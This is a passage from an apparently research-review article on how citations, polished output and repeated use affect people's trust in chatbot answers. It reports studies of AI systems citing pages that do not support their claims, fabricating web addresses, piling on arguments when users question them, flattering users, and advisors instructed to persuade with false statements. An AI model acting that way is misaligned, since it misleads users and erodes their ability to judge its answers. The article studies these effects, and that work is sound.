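| Language that invokes a source | "According to NASA, the Webb telescope took it" | NASA may never have published this |
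| A visible citation | A small numeral after the sentence | The numeral may lead nowhere |
| A working link | The numeral opens a page on NASA's website | The page may be about something else |
| A source that supports the claim | The page credits the Webb telescope | The page may be wrong |

Readers can see an answer's wording and citation number at a glance, but they have to click the link to find out whether it works and read the page to find out whether it supports the claim. The newsletter writer never opened her link, so she knew only that the answer had a citation.

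A citation that the reader hasn't opened is still some evidence for a claim when a person wrote both, but a language model can generate a plausible reference as easily as a plausible sentence. The experiments below tested visible citations and, to some extent, whether the links worked and were relevant, but they didn't test answers that mention a source without linking to it.

### Relevant and random citations

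In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from ChatGPT and were cut to three sentences. Each participant saw either no citations, one per answer or five per answer. Of the 197 who saw citations, 110 got relevant ones, which the researchers found by searching Google for pages that matched the answer. The other 87 got random ones, taken from earlier participants' questions. The paper doesn't report whether the relevant pages supported the answers.

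Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase of about 0.4 points is a sixth of a standard deviation, and the difference between one citation and five was not significant. Cited answers also took slightly longer because the software had to run the search, and this delay may have had a small effect on trust.

According to the paper's abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random. This may well be true, but the paper doesn't test it directly. Its regression gives +0.39 points for having citations and −0.27 for random ones, which would leave a gain of 0.13 for random citations if the 0.39 described relevant citations alone. But cited answers as a whole would then have scored about 0.28 points above uncited ones, and the actual gap was 0.41. The analysis probably sorted even the people who saw no citations into "random" and "relevant" groups,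 which would make the gain from random citations about 0.26.

The design made it unlikely that random citations would lower trust much compared with relevant ones. Each citation was a numeral that showed its web address only when a participant hovered over it. Participants hovered over citations in 193 of the 1,976 cited answers, or just under 10%. In the rest, random and relevant citations looked the same.

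This makes even the 0.27-point penalty for random citations puzzling. If it came only from people who checked the citations, they would have had to rate those answers nearly 3 points lower. But the ones they checked averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all cited answers, so much of the penalty may be chance.

### Does checking a citation lower trust?

People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. The abstract describes this as "a significant decrease in trust when participants checked the citations", but checking may not have caused the lower trust. Participants chose whether to check, and someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to look at its sources.

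Suppose people rate their trust in 100 answers, giving a 6 to the 50 that seem dubious and a 9 to the 50 that seem sound. They check 9 of the dubious answers and 1 of the sound ones, and checking never changes a rating. The checked answers average 6.3 and the unchecked ones 7.6, so checking appears to lower trust by 1.3 points even though it has no effect.

Ding and colleagues also treat distrust as the cause of checking in their theory. They draw on the philosopher Annette Baier, who held that to trust someone is partly to stop monitoring them, so they use trust to predict checking in their regression. They adjust for traits such as gender and politics (men, liberals and city dwellers checked more), but they can't adjust for how dubious each answer looked to the reader.

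Following the same people over time gives somewhat better evidence, because it removes the effect of stable differences in how trusting people are. Ding and colleagues compared ratings of the three answers before a check with ratings of the three after it and found no significant change, even when the citation was random. With only 193 checked answers, they could have missed a modest fall. People may also have given a lower rating to the answer they checked without losing trust in the chatbot.

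The same selection problem affects any comparison between people who open sources and people who don't. To measure the effect of checking, researchers could ask a random half of participants to open a source. They would need to compare everyone they asked with everyone they didn't, including people who ignored the request, because counting only those who complied would reintroduce the selection problem.

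### Valid and invalid links in AI search

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger preregistered experiment in spring 2024. Their 4,927 participants matched the US adult population fairly closely on age, gender and ethnicity. Each person read answers to nine search queries on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccine schedules. Every group read the same text, taken from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results.

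The trust score was the average of participants' ratings, from 1 to 7, of each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend. The table compares three groups with a group that saw plain AI answers.

| Presentation | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI answer with references | +0.09 | +0.12 |
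| Same text presented as a traditional search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| AI answer with uncertainty highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |

The effect of references in Li and Aral's study is small and less certain than their main analysis suggests. That analysis gives p < .001, but it treats each person's nine ratings as independent. Their check that randomly reshuffled people between groups gave p = .030, which corresponds to a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.17 points. Ding and colleagues also treated ratings as independent. If their participants were about as consistent as Li and Aral's, a similar correction would make the effect of citations borderline significant and the penalty for random citations not significant.

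People in the references group saw some answers with only valid links and others in which Li and Aral had replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. They trusted the answers with a bad link 0.02 points less, with an interval of about −0.05 to 0.01, so the bad link made almost no difference. Li and Aral state in their abstract that references raise trust even when they are "incorrect or hallucinated", but their experiment supports this only for answers with one bad link. People might trust an answer less if all its links were invented, at least if they tried more than one.

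It is also unclear how many participants clicked any of the references. They spent about six seconds longer on pages with references, but the click data covered all clicks on a page, including those on the rating scales.

Two of Google's answers happened to be wrong. The one about fighting inflation suggested higher government spending and lower taxes, which are ways of fighting deflation. References significantly increased trust in this answer, even though the title of the cited article, "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", hinted at the mistake. They had no significant effect on trust in the wrong answer about vaccines. Two questions can't settle much, but the inflation result shows that references can raise trust in a wrong answer.

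Li and Aral report that people trusted AI search less than traditional search on average. The difference in trust was only 0.04 points and was not statistically significant in the reshuffling check (p = .27), though the difference in willingness to share was (p = .024). Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search* reports a far wider gap in a YouGov survey from July 2026, with traditional search engines leading AI by more than 40 points. The two results are compatible because people can distrust AI search in general and still believe a particular answer.

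The highlighting was green for claims with valid references and orange for claims where the researchers had found conflicting evidence online. Some answers had both colors and others only orange, and people trusted the orange-only answers 0.34 points less. If about half the highlighted answers were orange-only, people must have trusted those with both colors about as much as plain answers. According to the abstract, highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but no group saw green alone. The fall in trust may also have been appropriate, since the orange claims were disputed.

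Neither experiment recorded whether people adopted wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with Theta, an invented AI, real and mostly accurate sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers. One participant called missing links "a red flag". Irrelevant sources could remove that warning without helping readers spot the error. To test this, researchers would need to pair right and wrong answers with supporting sources, irrelevant sources or no sources, and record which answers people accept.

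### Do people prefer answers with more citations?

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes from people who put a question to two anonymous AI models with web search. Answers with more citations tended to win. All else being equal, an answer with a lead of one standard deviation in the number of citations had about a 55% chance of winning. These votes measure preference, which may differ from trust.

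For about 800 conversations, an AI model judged whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. Answers with more irrelevant citations were more likely to win users' votes, and this link was almost as strong as the one for supporting citations (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant link with winning. Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Answers with many irrelevant citations may also have had other qualities that voters liked.

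Trained evaluators can be lenient about citations too. *Plausibility as Failure* describes a case in which evaluators rated a chatbot's references positively although most of the references didn't address the question about classroom teaching.

None of the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) noticed that the chatbot had assumed the teacher was Portuguese and then talked about Beijing.

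Experts seem less swayed by the number of citations alone. *SciArena* (2025) found that researchers using a similar site for questions about scientific literature clearly preferred citations that were relevant and matched the claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of that site's comparisons and found that an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win.

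That result holds the diversity of sources constant, and greater diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 points. The experts may therefore have disliked repeated citations of the same few papers rather than long lists of sources. In a second, much smaller dataset, Hou and colleagues found that experts also penalized answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. The experts in both datasets knew the field and had access to the sources. But the questions and answers also differed from those on Search Arena, so expertise may not fully explain the contrast.

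### How often do citations support their claims?

A citation is a better sign that a claim is reliable if cited sources usually support the claims they are attached to. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do for 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with citations. Software checked whether each link opened, and an AI judge decided whether the page was on topic and supported the claim. The table shows four of the models.

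| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Someone who opened a few of these links and glanced at the pages would usually have missed the problem, because finding it requires comparing each page with the claim it is cited for.

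The support figures may be too low. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the model may not have meant to source. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. Among other audits, *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that 40% to 68% of citations from AI search engines were accurate. In a benchmark described in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), the range was 78% to 94% for systems that write research reports. That paper also found that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were fabricated.

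Citations became less reliable when models could do more research. As Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on a model's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages.

Answers can become more accurate while their citations get worse. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 New York Times article carried by the Miami Herald, reports that the startup Oumi ran 4,326 searches before and after Google upgraded the model behind AI Overviews. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. As a result, the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. Google objected that the test questions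 contained errors and didn't reflect what people search for. Oumi's checks also relied on AI, which can make mistakes.

A linked page that supports the answer could be a better sign that the answer is correct than a link alone. But in Oumi's second test, a user who rejected every answer without full support would have rejected more than half of the correct ones. Reading the source can still expose a mistake. When someone asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the AI Overview reported no record of his induction, but it linked to the organization's website, which listed him.

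## How often do users check AI answers, and what do they miss?

In recorded conversations, users visibly question about three in ten of the checkable answers they reply to. They seldom open the sources an answer cites. It is much less clear how many errors they miss, because few studies of everyday use establish which answers were wrong. The best evidence about experts comes from a trial in which doctors scored lower when ChatGPT's suggestions contained planted mistakes.

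### What users write after an answer

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analyzed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. Some pairs came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people shared publicly, and the study used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. The rest came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to have them recorded. A language model sorted the users' messages into four groups.

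| Label | What the user does | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking | Asks for evidence, reasons or confirmation | "What's your source for that?" |
| Challenging | Disputes the answer or offers a correction | "Wasn't the first picture taken in 2004?" |
| Accepting | Carries on without questioning the answer | "Great, now write a caption" |
| Not qualifying | Doesn't clearly engage with a checkable claim | "ok" |

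Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 pairs in the first three groups. A challenge counted whether or not the user was right, and a check counted even if it only reassured the user, as some may have. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that when 72 consultants questioned GPT-4's advice on a business case, the model tended to produce more arguments for its original conclusion.

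The 28.7% figure is probably too low for the exchanges it covers. One person reviewed 650 of the labels and agreed with 89% of the checks and 92% of the challenges, but only 81% of the acceptances. At those error rates, the true share would be between about 29% and 44%, depending on what the mislabeled replies really were. Another count is somewhat reassuring. In *WildReward* (2026), a different model classified 17% of 10,000 WildChat replies as negative feedback, such as pointing out errors. Biswas and Lin's figures imply that checks and challenges also made up 17% of all WildChat replies, although a polite request for a source would not count as negative feedback.

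However, 28.7% may well be too high as an estimate for all answers, because the analysis includes only answers that got a reply. It would leave out the newsletter writer, who pasted the chatbot's claim without replying, and anyone else who asked one question, took the answer and left.

### Appeals to authority and missing links

Biswas and Lin also searched the answers for phrases that invoke an authority, such as "research suggests". They found such phrases in 31.9% of the answers that users engaged with, while only 1.33% contained an explicit web address. Answers that invoked an authority were hardly more likely than others to include an address.

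The word patterns were wrong in about a third of the roughly 20 flagged answers that a person reviewed, so the share of answers that really invoked an authority may be closer to 21% than 31.9%. The saved records also omit some links. Only 0.5% of the saved answers from Perplexity, a search tool built around cited sources, contained a web address. A separate data field kept some of its sources, but 39.8% of its answers with citation-like wording had no saved source of any kind. Users may have seen sources on the screen that the export dropped, so the gap between 31.9% and 1.33% doesn't reliably show how much evidence they could inspect.

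### Why an answer's wording predicts little

Biswas and Lin tested whether eleven features of an answer, including links, hedges, confident wording and refusals, predicted what the user did next. The features alone gave an average AUC of 55%, where 50% is chance. The topic and purpose of the user's first message and how far the conversation had gone together gave a slightly higher AUC of 59%.

One reason is that uncertain wording, a common cue, made little difference. It went with a 10% higher ratio of checks to acceptances and a 4% higher ratio of challenges to acceptances. Refusals roughly doubled both ratios, but they occurred in only 0.6% of answers. Reactions to the same cue also differed by task. In technical help, users were more likely to check an uncertain answer but less likely to challenge it. The transcripts also don't record what the user already knew, which probably matters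 more than any of these features.

Weak prediction is consistent with the experiments on tone. Suppose half of all answers had a cue that raised the rate of checking and challenging from 25% to 31%. This effect is about as large as the effect of first-person hedges on agreement in the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues. That cue alone would give an AUC of only about 54%.

The records also can't show which features cause users to scrutinize answers. Users checked and challenged answers with web addresses more often, although in experiments citations slightly raise the trust people report. Chatbots may include links more often when a user has asked for evidence or the topic is contested.

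### Scrutiny clusters in some conversations

Conversations varied widely around the 28.7% average. Biswas and Lin studied 18,847 conversations with at least five of these exchanges. In the top tenth, users checked or challenged about 71% of the answers or more. If every reply had the same 28.7% chance of being a check or challenge, only about 3% of five-exchange conversations would reach that level, and even fewer of the longer ones.

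Questioning one answer seems to do little to make a user question the next. Users challenged 34.6% of answers right after a challenge and only 10.1% right after accepting one, but when Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the replies within each conversation, about three quarters of that difference remained. Most of the difference therefore arose because some conversations contained more challenges throughout.

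These heavily questioned conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) and information seeking (12.4%) than in writing (5.2%). Differences between conversations accounted for about 21% of the variation in scrutiny, and still accounted for 18% after adjusting for topic, model, length and similar factors. Some users may question everything out of habit, as many participants seemed to in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. Others may have had a run of bad answers, or code that kept failing. The data can't separate these explanations, but any of them would mean that in many other conversations, users visibly challenge almost none of the errors.

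### Checking outside the chat

A user who looks up a claim elsewhere and finds that it is right may carry on without mentioning the check, so the transcript shows only acceptance. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Most (94.7%) said they verified answers some of the time, while 3.9% said never and 1.4% said always. The most common method was looking for more information online, and one of the least common was asking the chatbot how confident it was, so chat records may miss most of the checking that people do.

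Browsing records suggest that people who tell surveys they check AI answers "some of the time" may do so very rarely. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used a month of browsing data from 900 US adults. On pages with a Google AI Overview, people clicked a source cited in the Overview in about 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in another 8%, and some of those ordinary clicks may also have been checks. On pages without an Overview, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits. The comparison is observational, and many searches don't need checking.

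People asked to judge an answer's accuracy don't necessarily open its sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but their click rate was only about 12%. The sample is so small that this is very weak evidence.

### Do users question wrong answers more often?

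Biswas and Lin didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so the 28.7% rate doesn't show how well users caught errors. Users might have caught most errors if they questioned mainly wrong answers, but about 71% of errors would have passed without comment if they questioned answers at random.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) provides some evidence from 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the chatbot clearly agreed or disagreed with a position the user had stated. One AI model judged whether the chatbot was right and whether the user's reply disputed or doubted what the chatbot had written.

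| What the chatbot did | Users who pushed back when it was judged right | Users who pushed back when it was judged wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreed with the user | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| Agreed with the user | 7.2% | 12.2% |

Users were only slightly more likely to object to the chatbot's wrong answers than to its right ones. If every reply without pushback counts as acceptance, their ability to tell the two apart (d′) was about 0.15 when the chatbot disagreed with them and 0.30 when it agreed. When users held a wrong belief and the chatbot agreed with it, 88% let the answer stand, presumably because they had a reason for holding that belief.

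The real rates of pushback are probably higher than these estimates, because the labeling model missed more than half of the disagreements in a separate test. The judgments of correctness were also uncertain. When a second AI model judged a smaller set of the disagreements, users had pushed back against 13.8% of the right ones and 26.6% of the wrong ones (a d′ of about 0.46), which would still leave most of the wrong answers unchallenged. All the conversations involved a position the user already held, so the results may not apply to someone who asks a question with no answer in mind.

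### Polished output in Anthropic's AI Fluency Index

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) suggests that people question a chatbot less when it makes something that looks finished. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used AI classifiers to look for 11 user behaviors in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. It compared the 12.3% of conversations that produced an artifact, such as code, a document or an interactive tool, with the rest. The report describes some of Claude's output as "polished", but nobody rated how polished anything was.

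| User behavior | Difference in conversations with artifacts |
| --- | --- |
| Pointing out missing context | −5.2 percentage points |
| Checking facts | −3.7 percentage points |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 percentage points |
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 percentage points |

These differences are all unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% margin of error for samples of this size is at most about 3.0 points. Lower involvement doesn't explain the drop in questioning either. Users gave more instructions and went through more rounds of revision when Claude was making an artifact, and conversations with revisions generally contained far more questioning. The largest of the three drops was in how often users pointed out missing context, and omissions were also the errors that people missed most often in the experiment by Park and colleagues.

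The finding is only a correlation between the type of output and what users wrote. Anthropic suggests that users may see no need to question work that looks finished, but it gives two other explanations. Factual precision may matter less for many artifacts, such as the layout of an app. Users may also evaluate artifacts outside the conversation, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. This last explanation seems especially likely for code, because running a program is often a better test than asking the chatbot to explain it. An experiment could separate the explanations by giving people the same content, including the same errors, as either a finished document or plain text.

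### Doctors given flawed suggestions

Unlike these records, the randomized trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* shows what happens when experts receive a wrong answer on a subject they know. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual medical references.

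In one trial, half the doctors got ChatGPT's unmodified, error-free suggestions, and the other half got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a public record of the trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

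Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, their final choice and the next steps they proposed.

| Measure | Error-free suggestions | Some flawed suggestions | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
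| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, although only three had flawed suggestions. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the doctors who were shown flawed suggestions averaged about 62% on both measures in the cases with errors. They didn't follow the bad advice every time, but neither their expertise nor their training in AI fully protected them.

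The trial can't show how much of the drop came from flawed suggestions misleading doctors, because it had no group working without AI. If doctors on their own would also have scored about 62% on those three cases, the flawed suggestions did no net harm, and the other group scored higher because it received good advice. If they would have scored 75%, the flawed suggestions lowered their scores. The paper attributes the whole drop to automation bias, meaning excessive reliance on a machine's output, but the trial's design can't support that claim.

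A low score also doesn't prove a doctor overlooked the error. The doctors didn't have to flag mistakes, and some may have doubted a suggestion without finding a better diagnosis. With only three flawed cases, the result depends heavily on how hard those errors were to spot. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) when they saw ratings of how accurate ChatGPT's suggestions were likely to be. Doctors can evidently do better with flawed advice when they are warned where to look for errors.

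## Does trust rise with use when errors go unnoticed?

Using a chatbot probably doesn't raise trust in it much by itself, even when the user misses its errors. In the best experiments on this question, people followed an AI advisor about as often after four wrong answers as after four right ones, unless the researchers told them the correct answers. Reliance was already high in the first conversation, which left little room for it to grow. But each participant had only five short conversations, so the results can't show what happens over months of ordinary use.

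### A simple learning model

A small model shows when missed errors should raise trust. Suppose a share e of a chatbot's answers are wrong. The user notices a share d of those errors and counts every other answer as a success. Then

observed success rate = 1 − e × d

while the true success rate is 1 − e. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time and the user notices a quarter of its errors, it appears to be right 95% of the time. These numbers only illustrate the idea and don't come from an experiment.

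Missed errors also make chatbots look more alike. To a user who notices a quarter of the errors, a chatbot that is right 80% of the time would appear 95% accurate, and one that is right 60% of the time would appear 90% accurate. A difference of 20 percentage points would look like 5.

Users can also raise false alarms. If they mistake a share f of the right answers for errors, then

observed success rate = 1 − e × d − (1 − e) × f

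With f at 5%, the chatbot that is right 80% of the time appears 91% accurate. With f at about 19%, the false alarms cancel out the missed errors and it appears 80% accurate. The user would then be right about the chatbot's overall accuracy but often wrong about which answers were bad.

Suppose trust is the user's estimate of the chance that the next answer is right. Each apparent success moves it a tenth of the way toward 100%, and each noticed error moves it a tenth of the way toward 0%. On average, trust then drifts toward the observed success rate, which is 95% if there are no false alarms, so it rises with use only if it began below that rate. A user who starts at 80%, which is perfectly calibrated, will be at about 90% after ten answers, having become overconfident through experience. A user who starts at 99% will drift down toward 95%.

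In the model, users treat an unchecked answer as a success, as the newsletter writer did. More careful users would learn only from the answers they had checked. If they checked a random quarter of the answers and caught every error in them, they would see an accuracy of about 80% and have no reason to grow more trusting over time. A confident tone makes people report fewer errors, so it might also lower d. The main experiments on repeated use don't vary tone, so they can't show whether it makes trust grow.

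### Five conversations with an AI advisor

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on how an advisor's record affects how much people later rely on that advisor. In the first, students answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They were right about half the time. Each student then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

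The researchers chose which answer the model would argue for in each conversation. They told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make false statements. The students knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" that might not always be correct.

In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the right answer four times, twice or never, depending on the student's group. It sided with the student in two of them and opposed the student in the other two. In the fifth conversation it always opposed the student, and in every group it was right for about half the students. Differences between the groups in the fifth conversation should therefore come from the advisor's earlier accuracy, not from the quality of its final answer.

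The main measure was persuader success, the share of conversations after which the student chose the advisor's answer. In the fifth conversation, choosing that answer meant switching. Persuader success measures reliance and counts a switch to a wrong answer the same as a switch to a right one.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students did the same without this feedback. The table shows persuader success in the fifth conversation.

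| Advisor's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, students followed the always-right advisor significantly more often than the always-wrong one. They followed the advisor with the mixed record at a rate between the two, not significantly different from either. Without feedback, an advisor's record made no visible difference to how often students followed it. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gap between the always-right and always-wrong advisors without feedback runs from −12 to 14 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

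Students who had just learned that the advisor was wrong four times in a row still followed it 61% of the time on the fifth question. They felt very unsure about that question, with an average confidence of 21%. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, so much of the 61% may be guessing.

The first two experiments took place at different times, and their students may have differed. The third experiment removed this problem by assigning 420 students at random to get feedback or not. It also compared conversations with bare hints, in which the AI only stated an answer. The final question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Persuader success on this question therefore directly measures overreliance.

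| Format and feedback | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint without feedback | 19% | 16% |

The AI's record again mattered only when students got feedback. In conversations without feedback, students followed the always-wrong advisor more often, but the difference of 10 points has a rough confidence interval of −10 to 30 and could easily be due to chance. Still, the always-wrong advisor persuaded almost half of these students to abandon a correct answer they had been nearly certain of.

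### Did people miss the errors or fail to learn from them?

Students resisted some of the wrong answers. In the second experiment, where nobody got feedback, the always-right advisor persuaded 83% of the students who disagreed with it in the first four conversations, while the always-wrong advisor persuaded 53%. A similar gap appeared in the first conversation, before either advisor had a track record, so it probably came from the answers and the arguments for them. Yet in the fifth conversation, students followed both advisors about equally often.

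Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a paper on repeated use of AI, similarly distinguishes whether evidence changes a person's stated belief about an AI from how much the belief changes.

The learning model offers a less dramatic explanation, which is that four conversations were too few. If trust moves a tenth of the way after each answer, the expected gap in trust between the always-right and always-wrong advisors after four answers is

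0.34 × (d − f)

With feedback, students learn of every error and have no false alarms, so the expected gap is 34 points. This happens to match the gap in the first experiment, where persuader success was 95% for one advisor and 61% for the other. Without feedback, if each rejected answer counts as a noticed error, students notice 47% of errors (d) and have false alarms on 17% of correct answers (f), so the expected gap is only about 10 points. Including the conversations in which the advisor agreed with the student would shrink the gap further, because people have less reason to doubt an answer they share.

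This calculation crudely treats persuader success as a measure of trust. But a gap of about 5 points would be well within the margin of error of these experiments. The results show that people learn much less without feedback, but they may still learn something. A series of 50 conversations would be a better test of whether they do.

Students' ratings suggest that they had learned a little. On a scale from 1 to 7, students without feedback rated how often the advisor said incorrect things at 3.0 if it had always been right and 4.0 if it had always been wrong. They rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 4.5 and 3.9, respectively, but this difference was not significant. Students with feedback followed the always-wrong advisor 61% of the time, yet then rated their likelihood of following it in a real situation at only 2.5. They had relied on the advisor despite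 reporting little trust in it, which Lee and See's account allows.

### Does reliance start high or grow?

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisors starts high and people lose it rather than gain it. The most direct evidence comes from their fourth experiment, in which 263 US adults discussed questions with either GPT-5 or another participant who had the same instructions to persuade. Everyone got feedback, and the advisor was right in either all or half of the first four conversations.

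Participants ended up with the AI's answer in 83% of all conversations and the human's answer in 65%, including conversations in which the advisor agreed with them from the start. When the advisor and participant disagreed in their first conversation, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time. By the final conversation, they ended up with the AI's answer 90% of the time if it had a perfect record and 55% if it had a mixed one. A human advisor's record made no significant difference (51% and 45%).

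The AI's lead over humans may not be due to greater trust in AI. Nobody told participants whether their advisor was a human or an AI, although 94% of those talking to the AI guessed correctly. The AI's messages were about four times as long, and its arguments were probably better. Even when defending the right answer, human advisors made false statements (one claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall) in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI.

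The finding that reliance doesn't grow has two exceptions. One is a group in the third experiment that got no feedback and talked to an advisor that was always right until the final conversation. When the advisor disagreed with these students, its success in persuading them rose from 65% in the first conversation to 100% in the fourth, though the 100% figure rests on only 18 conversations. Its success fell to 38% in the final conversation, when it argued against each student's surest correct answer. Unnoticed errors can't explain the earlier rise, because the advisor hadn't yet made any. Students who talked to an always-wrong advisor without feedback showed no such rise.

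The other exception comes from the fourth experiment. In the planned analysis, an always-right AI's success rose only from 83% to 90%, which was not significant. But the comparison favored the first conversations, because most of them involved right answers, which were easier to defend. In the final conversation, the AI defended a wrong answer half the time. In an exploratory analysis that used first conversations with an equal chance of a right or wrong answer, success rose from 74% to 90% (p = .041). With a different baseline, the increase was only marginally significant (p = .098).

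A comparison within the third experiment also suggests that people can gain trust when someone confirms that the AI was right. After the advisor had given four right answers, 67% of students who had received feedback gave up a correct answer on its advice, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. This comparison was not planned. If the groups were about equal in size, the confidence interval for the 29-point difference is roughly 10 to 48 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

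However, the feedback also told students they had been wrong on two of the four earlier questions, despite being confident about them. They may have followed the advisor more because they had lost confidence in their own judgment.

It is also doubtful that the high starting point reflects trust. In the third experiment's feedback groups, students who disagreed with a bare hint on the first question followed it only about 30% of the time, compared with 74% and 61% for conversations. If students had trusted AI from the start, they should have followed the hint nearly as often. Much of their early reliance was probably a response to the AI's arguments, although the researchers described the hint as coming from an "experimental" assistant, which may have put some students off.

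Unlike ordinary chatbots, the advisors had instructions from the researchers to persuade people of an assigned answer. A chatbot that makes a mistake without such instructions might argue for it less forcefully, or back down as soon as the user objects. Jones and colleagues note that it could also be more convincing when defending an answer it chose itself. Participants had no financial incentive to be accurate, and no popular chatbot is wrong every time.

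The AI also abandoned its assigned answer more often as the session went on, in 0.8% of first conversations and 9.0% of fifth conversations. Almost all of these reversals happened when it was defending a wrong answer, so they could have hidden a small rise in reliance on the always-wrong advisor.

None of the four experiments assigned people to different tones. Participants were more likely to end up agreeing with an AI that flattered them in its first message (the odds were about 2.5 times as high), but the experiment didn't control when the AI flattered. The finding therefore can't show whether a flattering chatbot gains more trust over time.

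### How people judge an advisor without feedback

Some older experiments found that people can learn how good an advisor is without being told the answers. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, studied how advisors gain and lose a reputation. According to Jones and colleagues, participants guessed the years of historical events, saw an advisor's estimate along with a range, and could tell good advisors from bad ones without feedback.

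Yaniv and Kleinberger thought an advisor's estimates could reveal uncertainty or ignorance in several ways. A very wide range shows that the advisor is unsure. An estimate of 1450 for the signing of the US Constitution shows ignorance, because most people know that it is centuries too early, while 1778 is close enough to fit what many people half remember. But when a question has only two options, a wrong answer can't be absurdly far off, and a chatbot can defend it with a plausible argument.

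In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) examined a more general method, judging advisors by how often they agree with you. Their first experiment had 46 participants, half of whom got feedback. Two boxes of dots flashed for about a sixth of a second, and participants said which had more dots and how sure they were. They then heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisors and could revise their answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time.

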